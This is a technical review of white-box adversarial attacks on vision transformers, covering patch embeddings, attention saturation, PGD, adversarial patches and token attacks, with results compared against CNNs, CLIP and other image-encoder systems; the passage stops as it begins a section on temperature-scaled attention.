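# White-box adversarial attacks on vision transformers: patches, position embeddings and attention

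## How a vision transformer reads an image and what a white-box attacker can change

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small square tiles, turns each tile into a vector, and relates the vectors to one another through an operation called self-attention. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They applied the transformer, a neural network that had come to dominate language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Most image classifiers at the time were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as the ResNet family, which build up their features from small local filters. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, ViTs approached or beat the best CNNs of the day at classifying photographs.

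An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, often too subtle for a person to notice, that causes a wrong output. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the output. Some white-box attacks work on any neural network. Others exploit features specific to a vision transformer (ViT): the division of the image into patches, the vectors that record each patch's position, or the attention that carries information between patches. These attacks are hard to judge without knowing the model's arithmetic, so it helps to follow one image through the model.

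### From pixels to tokens

Take ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, which has 12 layers and 86 million weights. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The model cuts the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 image patches. With height $H$, width $W$ and patch side $P$, their number is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16^2} = 196.$$

The model flattens each image patch into a row $\mathbf{x}_p^i$ of 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 numbers, then multiplies it by a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$, the patch embedding. The result is a token, the vector that represents the patch in the layers that follow. Tokens in ViT-B/16 also happen to have 768 entries, but those in the "Large" model have 1,024.

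Two more ingredients go in before the first layer. One is the class token, an extra learned vector that is the same for every image and sits at the front of the sequence. The model will read the label from it at the end. It brings the count to 197. The other is a set of position embeddings, one learned vector per token, which the model adds to the tokens to record where each image patch lay. Written out token by token, the step that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe is

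$$\mathbf{z}_0^0 = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}_0, \qquad \mathbf{z}_0^i = \mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{e}_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196.$$

The lower index gives the layer and the upper index gives the token, with the class token numbered 0. Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the learned vector of the class token, $\mathbf{E}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, and the position embeddings $\mathbf{e}_0$ to $\mathbf{e}_{196}$ are the 197 rows of a matrix $\mathbf{E}_{pos}$.

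Self-attention does not account for the order of its inputs, so the model needs the position embeddings to represent where each patch sits in the image. Without $\mathbf{E}_{pos}$, shuffling the 196 image patches would leave the class token's output unchanged. The embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but the model learns it. After training, neighbouring image patches have similar position embeddings, as do image patches in the same row or column.

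This first step is linear and processes each patch separately, so an attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels of image patch $i$ adds exactly $\delta\mathbf{E}$ to token $i$ and leaves the other 196 tokens unchanged. The change can affect those other tokens only through attention.

### Attention, one query at a time

Each of the 12 layers begins by rescaling the tokens (an operation called layer normalisation, LN below). It then computes three projections of every token, a query, a key and a value:

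$$[\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{k}, \mathbf{v}] = \mathbf{z}\,\mathbf{U}_{qkv}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = A\mathbf{v}.$$

The model matches one token's query against the keys of all 197 tokens, its own included. The match is a dot product, which the model divides by $\sqrt{D_h}$ to keep it in a reasonable range; the result is the attention score. The softmax then turns the 197 scores for a query into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

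$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

What token $i$ receives is the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

As one key's score rises above the others, its attention weight climbs fast in the middle of the range and then flattens, a state known as saturation. If all 197 scores for a query are 0, every exponential is 1, so each key gets 1/197 of the attention, about half a percent, and the query receives a plain average of the whole image. If one key's score rises to 8 while the rest stay at 0, its weight becomes 2,981 / (2,981 + 196), or about 94%, since $e^8$ is about 2,981. The other 196 keys share the remaining 6%, so the query receives nearly the value of one token. A score of 4 would give that key 22%, and a score of 12 would give it 99.9%.

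A score of 8 is also realistic. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head works with vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 entries. The head divides the dot product of a query and a key by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so a query and a key whose entries all equal 1 have a score of 64 / 8 = 8.

The example concerned one query, but each key is compared with every query. If one token's key matches most of the queries in a head, that token can receive most of the attention from the entire image in a single layer. In a CNN, a small filter passes information only to nearby positions, so a local disturbance needs many layers to spread.

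The model joins the outputs of the 12 heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix, which gives multi-head self-attention (MSA). A small two-layer network (the MLP) then processes each token separately. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the tokens that enter a layer, the layer computes

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{z} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z})), \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{u} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{u})).$$

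The terms before the plus signs carry the old token forward, so attention adds to a token rather than replacing it. This gives the model some protection, because the token's earlier content stays in the sum even when a head attends to the wrong tokens. After the twelfth layer, the model takes only the class token, $\mathbf{y} = \text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{12}^0)$, and a final linear layer turns it into a score for each possible label. The image patches therefore affect the label only through the information that attention has added to the class token.

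### Two kinds of limit

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) defines the white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture and trained weights. Every step above is differentiable, so this attacker can backpropagate from the output through each softmax and $\mathbf{E}$ to individual pixels. A black-box attacker must rely on queries to the model or on a substitute model.

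A threat model specifies both what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Without a limit on changes, the attacker could swap in a different photograph. Researchers mostly use one of two limits.

The first is a norm-bounded perturbation, a faint change that may touch every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\mathbf{x}$ is the clean image and $y$ its true label, the attacker solves

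$$\max_{\mathbf{x}^{adv}} L(\mathbf{x}^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{x}^{adv} - \mathbf{x}\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The constraint prevents any colour value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, about 0.004.

The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

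$$\mathbf{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbf{x}+\mathcal{S}}\left(\mathbf{x}^t + \alpha \,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\theta, \mathbf{x}^t, y)\right)\right).$$

With the weights $\theta$ fixed, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has moved too far to the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the clean image, and the attacker repeats the process. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, used a limit of one grey level and eight steps of an eighth of a level each, so a pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit on the last step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and weaker, takes a single large step.

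Some evidence suggests that PGD comes close to finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they used only two datasets of very small images, and their attack maximised the loss on the label. Their results are a good reason to use PGD as a baseline, but weaker evidence that a model that withstands it is safe.

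The second limit is on area. In an adversarial patch the attacker overwrites one region of the image freely and touches nothing else:

$$\mathbf{x}^{adv} = (1 - \mathbf{m}) \odot \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m} \odot \delta,$$

where the mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The idea goes back to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, who built patches that work in any scene. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes their method as an operator that transforms the adversarial patch, pastes it at some location, and averages the objective over many images, locations and transformations. That averaging is what lets a printed patch survive a change of angle.

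Against ViTs, the region is often one image patch, exactly aligned with the grid. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, filled such a patch with random noise and then improved the noise over 10,000 gradient steps. Their nominal bound of 255/255 allowed any pixel value. This attacker controls 768 of the image's 150,528 colour values, or 0.5%, but the total change can be comparable to that of a small perturbation to every pixel. Shifting every colour value by one grey level adds up to at most 590 times the full range of a single value, while overwriting one image patch adds up to at most 768 times that range, all of it in one token.

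Two metrics report the outcome. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The fooling rate counts only images that the model got right beforehand: if there are $P$ of those and the attack causes $Q$ errors among them, then Gu and colleagues define

$$FR = \frac{Q}{P}.$$

Fooling rate and robust accuracy usually don't add up to 100%, because robust accuracy also counts as errors the images the model misclassifies without an attack. A model with 75.7% accuracy on clean images and 48.9% under attack has a fooling rate of roughly 35%, not 51%. Mahmood and colleagues, among others, compute robust accuracy only on images the model originally classified correctly, so their two figures do add up to 100%.

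Both metrics depend on the attack. A model can score well because it is robust or because its gradients are misleading, a condition called gradient masking. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so any published figure is an upper bound.

### What the attacker changes and what the attack aims at

In every attack described so far, the attacker changes pixels. The attacker's aim can still differ between attacks, and it is easy to confuse that aim with what the attacker changes.

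An attack can target patch content, making a token carry misleading evidence about what its image patch shows. It can target attention, choosing pixels so that one token's key matches as many queries as possible, as in the softmax example. It can also target position information. Editing an image can't alter the position embeddings, which are part of the weights, but it can imitate a change of position because the model adds position to content and passes on only the sum. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the embeddings of two places in the grid, a pixel change $\delta$ with $\delta\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_i$ gives the image patch at place $i$ the token it would have had at place $j$. In ViT-B/16 such a $\delta$ exists whenever $\mathbf{E}$ is invertible, though the resulting pixel values may fall outside the valid range.

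An attacker could also leave the image unchanged and alter the model's internal quantities directly, for example by adding noise to $\mathbf{E}_{pos}$ or to the attention scores. This requires write access to the model while it runs. An attacker with that access could just overwrite the predicted label, so the attack makes little sense as a security threat.

Tampering directly with a model's components is a sensible way to test how heavily it relies on each one, but it can't establish whether any actual image would push a component that far off course. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran such experiments without an adversary. They found that they could delete any single block except the first from a trained ViT without losing much accuracy. They also blocked attention between image patches while leaving the class token free to attend, which did serious damage in the first few layers but hardly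 mattered in the last few.

Someone standing in front of a camera controls only the scene, so the adversarial patch is their realistic option. Brown and colleagues could print their patch, place it in a scene, photograph it and fool the classifier. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence against such patches, assumes an attacker who prints the patch and sticks it onto the object, and notes that the first adversarial patch attacks were white-box. A norm-bounded perturbation requires more access than a patch. It changes only pixels, but someone has to edit the image file after the camera produces it and before the model receives it.

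### The 2021 case for robust transformers

By the end of 2021, a common view was that ViTs resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs do. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which set out to challenge that view, attributes it to three papers from 2021: one by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* by Shao, Shi and colleagues, and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges. All the evidence in question concerns norm-bounded attacks on models that had not been trained to resist them. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. DeiT is a ViT with a more data-efficient training recipe.

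| Source | Limit, in grey levels | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | about 0.25 | ViT-B/16: 48.9% | ResNet50-32x4d: 28.2% |
| Shao and colleagues | about 2.5 | ViT-B/16: 0.9% | ResNet50-32x4d: 0.4% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 1.3 million training images | 1 | ViT-B/16: 14.3% | ResNet-101x1: 2.0% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 12.8 million | 1 | ViT-B/16: 10.3% | ResNet-101x1: 10.5% |
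| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 300 million | 1 | ViT-B/16: 5.4% | ResNet-101x1: 8.1% |
| Fu and colleagues | about 0.25 | DeiT-S: 53.7% | ResNet-50: 35.0% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | about 16 | ViT-B/16: 0.0% | ResNet-50: 0.0% |

The main evidence is the large gap in the first row. The gap remains under AutoAttack, a tougher test that combines several attacks. Shao and colleagues measured 39.8% for ViT-B/16 and 13.2% for the ResNet. The ViT was trained on more images, which might explain its advantage, but two CNNs trained on even larger datasets did no better than the ResNet.

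The researchers argued that CNNs rely more than ViTs on high-frequency patterns, such as fine edges and lines, which a faint perturbation easily disturbs. To test this, they split each PGD perturbation by spatial frequency and applied only one part at a time. At a limit of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone cut the ResNet's accuracy to 3.3% and ViT-B/16's to 33.4%. The low-frequency part alone affected the two about equally, leaving them at 59.0% and 55.8% respectively. Adding convolutional layers in front of a ViT lowered its accuracy against the high-frequency part to 7.3%. These results are decent evidence for the explanation, but they offer little reassurance about security, because the full perturbation at the same limit brought every model's accuracy close to zero.

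The clearest advantage for ViTs is also somewhat suspect, because it appears when the perturbation is limited to 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. If the image's pixels start on whole grey levels, saving the attacked version as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds the entire perturbation away. At a limit of 16 grey levels, Mahmood and colleagues found no remaining advantage for ViTs, and they concluded that ViTs offer no extra security against a white-box attacker.

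The other two papers support the common view less firmly than their reputation suggests. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 was clearly more robust than the CNN when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but as the training set grew, it became about as robust and then less robust. They conclude that the two kinds of model are "equally vulnerable" to PGD. Aldahdooh and colleagues state in their abstract that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, based on a wide range of attacks and 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. But under PGD with the same kind of limit as in the table, their ResNets did better than ViT-B/16 and about as well as the larger ViT-L/16, and only the small ViT-S/16 did better than the ResNets.

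Differences in training complicate these comparisons. Gu and colleagues showed that choices unrelated to attention, such as how a network normalises its activations, significantly affect robustness. They warned against crediting the architecture for a robustness gap that the training recipe may have caused, so they trained ResNets with exactly the DeiT recipe before comparing the two. The 2021 comparisons mostly used models that had already been trained.

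So the evidence supported only a narrower claim, that ViTs of some sizes, trained on some datasets, often did better against very faint perturbations spread over the whole image. Fu and colleagues saw this advantage in their own tests, where DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by almost 19 points. But they suspected that ViTs did better because researchers had developed the attacks mostly for CNNs. PGD raises the loss on the label and contains no term for attention, the most distinctive part of a ViT. They found that the attention maps of DeiT-S looked much the same before and after a PGD attack, even in the deeper layers.

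## Rewriting a few patches: the adversarial token attack

An attacker who can freely change a small area of an image can concentrate the changes in a few tokens. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* and found the reverse of the ranking that results under PGD had suggested. When the attacker rewrote a single token, ResNets beat transformers by up to about 30 percentage points in robust accuracy. In *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, a later version from the 2023 ArtofRobust Workshop, Joshi, Akula and colleagues ran the attack on newer models and got much less uniform results.

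### Choosing the blocks and changing them

The attacker divides the image into $B$ non-overlapping square blocks and may change up to $K$ of them by any amount. Blocks 16 pixels wide match the patches of a model such as ViT-B/16, so changing $K$ blocks changes $K$ tokens. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also knows how the model's software rescales an image before the first layer.

Finding the best blocks by trial would take too long. There are about 2.3 billion ways to pick 5 image patches out of 196, and each would need its own attack. Joshi and colleagues use a shortcut, block saliency. They run the clean image through the model, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and take the length of that gradient over each block:

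$$S(\mathbf{x}_b) = \sqrt{\sum_{x_i \in \mathbf{x}_b} \left|\frac{\partial L(f(\mathbf{x}), y)}{\partial x_i}\right|^2}.$$

The attacker keeps the $K$ blocks with the highest saliency, $b_1$ to $b_K$, and leaves the rest of the image alone. A loop then moves the pixels in the chosen blocks up the gradient,

$$\mathbf{x}_{b_k} \leftarrow \mathbf{x}_{b_k} + \alpha \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_{b_k}} L,$$

with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. It recomputes the gradient after every step and stops when the label changes, or after 100 steps. To find the fewest blocks that will fool the model on a given image, the attacker tries one block, then two, and so on.

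For small changes, saliency is the right measure. If $\delta$ is a small change confined to the chosen blocks, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of $\delta$ and the gradient, which has an upper limit:

$$L(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - L(\mathbf{x}) \approx \sum_{k} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_{b_k}} L \cdot \delta_{b_k} \le \|\delta\|_2 \sqrt{\sum_k S(\mathbf{x}_{b_k})^2}.$$

The $K$ most salient blocks make the right-hand side as large as possible. But the approximation fails for large changes, which this attacker is allowed to make, so another block might be a better choice. Fu and colleagues instead pick a ViT's patch by the attention it receives, though they use saliency when they attack CNNs.

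In this loop, unlike in PGD, each step shrinks with the gradient. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has a tiny gradient when the model is very sure of the right label, so a hundred steps might barely move the pixels. Joshi and colleagues searched for the best attack settings for each model, which should help.

One of their results suggests that it did not help enough. They also ran a version of the attack that changes 256 single pixels anywhere in the image, the same number as in one 16 by 16 block. Those pixels could all lie in one block, so the best scattered attack must be at least as strong as the best one-block attack. Yet against ConvViT-Tiny, a small transformer with some convolutional layers, the scattered attack left robust accuracy at 18.35% and the one-block attack left it at 4.03%. The search missed much stronger attacks on that model, and it may have missed them on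 others.

### Which models fail

The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on 10,000 ImageNet images for eight of the models that Joshi and colleagues attacked. ViT-224 is a plain ViT, and the DeiT3 models use a later version of the DeiT recipe. Swin and CLIP are described below.

| Model | Clean | One 16×16 block | Five 16×16 blocks | Five 8×8 blocks | Five 4×4 blocks | 256 scattered pixels |
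|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 85.03 | 59.46 | 10.46 | 51.07 | 68.23 | 25.44 |
| DeiT3-Small | 81.46 | 21.34 | 0.25 | 12.62 | 46.47 | 4.14 |
| DeiT3-Large | 84.62 | 55.27 | 0.33 | 26.84 | 68.56 | 8.58 |
| ResNet50 | 80.10 | 38.33 | 4.65 | 22.89 | 46.88 | 9.03 |
| ResNet101-D | 82.10 | 54.53 | 19.28 | 44.65 | 63.44 | 33.78 |
| Swin-Base | 85.11 | 73.11 | 34.48 | 65.07 | 77.85 | 48.65 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.83 | 1.48 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 7.62 | – |
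| CLIP ResNet-50 | 58.36 | 6.55 | 0.23 | 1.84 | 10.87 | – |

The attack is certainly effective. Rewriting one block costs ViT-224 more than 25 points and DeiT3-Small 60.

Whether ViTs or CNNs rank higher depends on which models are compared. Under a one-block attack, DeiT3-Small trails ResNet101-D by 33 points, a gap like the one from 2021. But ViT-224 beats ResNet50 by 21 points and ResNet101-D by 5. Joshi and colleagues conclude that ViTs are much more sensitive to token attacks than the best current CNNs, but ViT-224 trails ConvNeXtV2-Base, a newer CNN that kept 64.47%, by only 5 points.

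The variation within a single family is larger than most of these gaps. Under a one-block attack, the five DeiT3 models range from 21.34% to 55.27%, and size doesn't explain the order, because DeiT3-Huge scored about the same as DeiT3-Small. DeiT3-Huge may have done worse because it uses 14-pixel patches, so a 16-pixel block covers parts of four tokens instead of one whole token. The models were also ready-made, with different training recipes, so the warning from Gu and colleagues about crediting the architecture applies here too.

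The ranking also changes with the number of blocks. ViT-224 is more robust than ResNet101-D at one block, about equal at two (39.95% and 39.62%) and much less robust at five. This is better evidence that ViTs are fragile than the 2021 paper's headline single-token result. A plain ViT can often withstand an attack on one token, but its accuracy falls faster than a good ResNet's as the attacker changes more.

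### Blocks smaller than a token

Joshi and colleagues then shrank the five blocks so that the attacker controlled only part of each attacked token. The transformers now roughly matched or beat the CNNs. Against five 4 by 4 blocks, ViT-224 kept 68.23% accuracy, compared with 63.44% for ResNet101-D. The researchers concluded that transformers can compensate for damage inside a token but become vulnerable when the block approaches the size of the token.

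I would put less weight on the token boundary than they do. Shrinking the five blocks from 16 to 8 pixels wide also cuts the attacked area by three quarters, from 1,280 pixels to 320. A fairer comparison keeps the area similar by setting the five 8 by 8 blocks against one 16 by 16 block, which has 256 pixels. Every model in the table did worse against the five small blocks than against the single large one, and DeiT3-Large fell from 55.27% to 26.84%. If transformers tolerated damage within a token well, partial damage to five tokens should not have hurt them so much more than the complete loss of one.

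The scattered attack also suggests that concentrating the changes in one token is not the most harmful use of a fixed number of pixels. With 256 pixels to place anywhere, the attacker reduced ViT-224's accuracy to 25.44%, compared with 59.46% for a whole block. Joshi and colleagues note that scattered pixels are harder to use in practice, since the attacker can't print them on a sticker.

### CLIP and the systems built on image encoders

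CLIP models did far worse than the rest. Rewriting one block cut the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 66.83% to 1.48%. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can classify an image without training on the labels, by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts that name each label.

CLIP was also weak with a ResNet-50 encoder, although Joshi and colleagues stress its weakness with transformer encoders. Its robust accuracy fell to 6.55%, while the ordinary ResNet50 kept 38.33%. A ResNet has no tokens, so most of the weakness must come from something the CLIP models share, such as their training or their way of choosing a label. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on labelled images raised robust accuracy under one block to 37.10%, but it gave little protection against five blocks, which left 3.53%.

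CLIP is also the exception to the results for small blocks. Five 4 by 4 blocks, just 80 pixels in total, cut the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 to 7.62%. More recently, *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with an even more restricted attack, which could change only two thin diagonal lines, fixed in advance, that cover about 1.04% of the pixels. On 300 photographs, the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 97% to 30%, and that of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 93% to 40.67%. The lines are too thin to fill an image patch, so the attack never controls a whole token.

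Other systems that contain a ViT also fail when an attacker changes a few patches. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) pasted one fixed pattern into 7 of 577 image patches and made BLIP, a captioning model, produce a chosen caption 94–96% of the time. Parekh made the pattern from only 20 images, and it worked on new ones. Whole patches worked better here than scattered pixels, which had to cover 25–35% of the image to do as well. This might differ from the earlier result because the attack had to force a particular caption with one pattern for all images, which is harder than causing any error on one image.

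In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied the top-$K$ idea to OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They chose under 10% of the patches by attention and changed pixel values by at most 4 grey levels, using gradients from only the vision part of the model. After six steps per camera frame, the robot failed every simulated task, compared with 23.5% of tasks without an attack. With only four steps, restricting the attack to the chosen patches did not reduce the failure rate, which was 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for an attack on the whole image.

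### What shifting the windows does in Swin

Swin-Base and the larger Swin model were the two most robust models under a one-block attack. Swin models, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), use much smaller image patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so a block of 16 by 16 pixels covers 16 tokens. Attention operates only inside windows of 7 by 7 tokens, so each query is compared with 49 keys. Every second layer shifts the window grid by three tokens in each direction, which lets tokens on opposite sides of a window border exchange information. Between stages, patch merging combines each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one.

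Joshi and colleagues suspected that Swin depends less on single tokens because its patches overlap. To test this, they trained versions with different shifts and attacked them with blocks of different sizes:

| Window shift | Clean | 4×4 blocks | 8×8 blocks | 16×16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.04 | 71.62 | 60.31 | 33.52 |
| 1 | 82.01 | 73.82 | 64.00 | 36.18 |
| 2 | 82.02 | 75.20 | 66.80 | 42.49 |
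| 3 | 81.94 | 74.37 | 64.55 | 38.07 |

Their description of the experiment doesn't match how Swin works. They define the shift as the number of pixels by which consecutive tokens overlap, and they credit patch merging with connecting the windows. In Liu and colleagues' design, the shift moves the borders of the attention windows. Image patches don't overlap at any shift, and patch merging happens whether or not the windows move. If the four versions differed only in their shift, the experiment provides no evidence about the effects of overlapping patches or patch merging.

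The version of Swin without shifted windows was the least robust at every block size, even though it delays the spread of damage between windows. In Swin's third stage, a 224-pixel image has 14 by 14 tokens in four windows, so without a shift, a damaged block can't affect tokens outside its own quarter of the image until the last stage. A plausible reason for the lower robustness is that shifted windows give intact tokens more routes by which to outweigh a damaged one. That is close to the redundancy that Joshi and colleagues propose, although overlapping patches are not its source.

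The effect is uneven and imprecisely measured. Robust accuracy against 16-pixel blocks peaks at shift 2, and the standard shift of 3 loses about half of the gain. Joshi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which might differ by several points. They also don't give the number of blocks attacked in this experiment, but the figures resemble those for five 16-pixel blocks on a ready-made Swin with the standard shift, which kept 30.73% accuracy. Their own version with that shift kept 38.07%, so differences in training or model size could matter nearly as much as the shift. If the attacker did have five blocks, most of Swin's advantage over the plain ViT would have to come from something other than the shift, because even the version without a shift kept 33.52%, compared with 10.46% for ViT-224.

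## Damaged patches and adversarial patches compared, and where a patch must sit

Gu and colleagues compared DeiT-small with ResNet50, and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. They gave both models in each pair the same training, which makes their comparison cleaner than Joshi and colleagues', which used ready-made models. Gu and colleagues then damaged some of the image patches, either with ordinary noise and blur or with an optimised attack. The transformers coped better than the ResNets with noise and blur, but much worse with the attack.

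### Two matched pairs

The two larger models are similar in size and clean accuracy. DeiT-small has 22 million weights and an accuracy of 79.85%, and ResNet50 has 25 million and 78.79%. The two smaller models differ more. DeiT-tiny has 5 million weights and an accuracy of 72.18%, and ResNet18 has 12 million and 69.39%.

The supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?* shows how much the training recipe can affect a network's vulnerability to patches. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18 four times on CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images, and varied only whether they used weight standardisation, which rescales the network's filters, and group normalisation, which rescales its activations. Both techniques stabilise training. An adversarial patch fooled the network on 35.9% of images with neither technique, just over 50% with either one alone, and 71.1% with both,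 while clean accuracy hardly changed. BiT, a family of ResNets, uses both techniques, but standard ViT and DeiT training uses neither, so comparing BiT with a ViT isn't fair.

A shared training recipe isn't perfectly neutral either, because DeiT's developers designed it for transformers. But the ResNet50 trained with it was within about a point of DeiT-small in accuracy, so the recipe can't have hurt the CNN much.

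The researchers applied 15 types of natural damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths. For the attack, they optimised a separate adversarial patch for each image and position. The table gives fooling rates for the larger pair, in percent.

| Damage | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 naturally corrupted image patches | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| One adversarial patch | 61.5 | 30.6 |
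| One adversarial patch, must produce a chosen label | 24.9 | 7.4 |
| One adversarial patch, at most 8 grey levels of change | 4.1 | 2.9 |

One adversarial patch, covering 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-small eight times as often as natural damage to 96 patches, which cover 49%. The attack also took fewer steps on the transformers. Successful attacks needed an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet50, compared with 65 and 342 for the smaller pair of models. When pixels could change by at most 8 grey levels, a single patch rarely fooled either DeiT-small or ResNet50. With more than four unrestricted patches, both models fail almost every time, so the comparison is no longer informative.

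*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) cites a conflicting result from Bai and colleagues, who found DeiTs and ResNets about equally robust to adversarial patches after training with similar augmentations (random changes to the training images). Unequal training probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both groups tried to remove it. Differences between the attacks are a more likely explanation. Gu and colleagues aligned their main attack exactly with the ViT's grid, and this alignment matters a good deal.

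### How far attention explains the contrast

Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. The weights in a CNN's filters are the same for every image, so a blurred region enters the calculation like any other. In a ViT, the weight a token receives depends on its content. If noise leaves an image patch with a key that matches few queries, the patch receives little attention from the other tokens. But an attacker can search for pixels that make the patch receive a lot of attention.

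Their evidence for the second half comes partly from gradient maps, which record how strongly each pixel would affect the score of a label if it changed slightly. They measured what share of the total gradient fell inside the adversarial patch, and how often the patch contained the pixel with the largest gradient of all. These are the figures for the true label, in percent:

| Model | Share of gradient inside the patch | Patch contains the largest gradient |
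|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DeiT-small | 1.98 | 8.30 |
| ResNet18 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04 | 3.67 |

An average image patch would hold 1/196 of the gradient, or 0.51%. DeiT-small's adversarial patch holds nearly four times that, while ResNet50's holds slightly less than average. The difference between the models is clear, but about 98% of DeiT-small's gradient still lies outside the patch.

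A pixel can have a large gradient because its token attracts attention or because the token's content is strong evidence for some label. The gradient map can't separate these two causes, so its values can't be read as attention weights.

Attention rollout measures attention more directly, since it starts from the attention weights. It averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the part of each token that bypasses attention, and multiplies the matrices across layers. The product estimates how much each image patch contributes to the class token. On DeiT, rollout also shows attention moving towards the adversarial patch.

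Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a token can rank high on the map while passing on very little. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (2023) reports that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers, a pattern rollout would hide because it multiplies attention across all layers. Rollout also doesn't work on a ResNet, so Gu and colleagues averaged the ResNet's feature maps instead. Since the two methods measure different quantities, the side-by-side pictures are suggestive at best.

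More importantly, both kinds of map show only that attention moved when the model failed. Changing the architecture is a better test. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but it mixes them with weights fixed after training, so an attacker can't make a patch count for more by changing its content. One adversarial patch fooled the base-sized Mixer 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet50. The rate for LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell between those of the CNNs and the ViTs. Mixer also differs from DeiT in other ways, but these results are the paper's best evidence that content-dependent attention causes much of the weakness.

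The explanation for natural damage is less certain because it rests on rollout pictures alone. Gradients on heavily corrupted images were too noisy to interpret. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch*, Guo (2023) suspects nearly the opposite, that self-attention easily becomes oversensitive to corrupted patches. In that work, even transformers designed for robustness lost more than 15% in accuracy on corrupted images. The two findings are compatible if ViTs are sensitive to damage but less so than a matched ResNet, and the 7.4% and 18.2% figures establish only that difference.

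### Dividing the scores by a temperature

If the trouble is that one key can take nearly all of a query's attention, an obvious remedy is to make the softmax less decisive. Gu and colleagues divide every attention score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/T}}.$$

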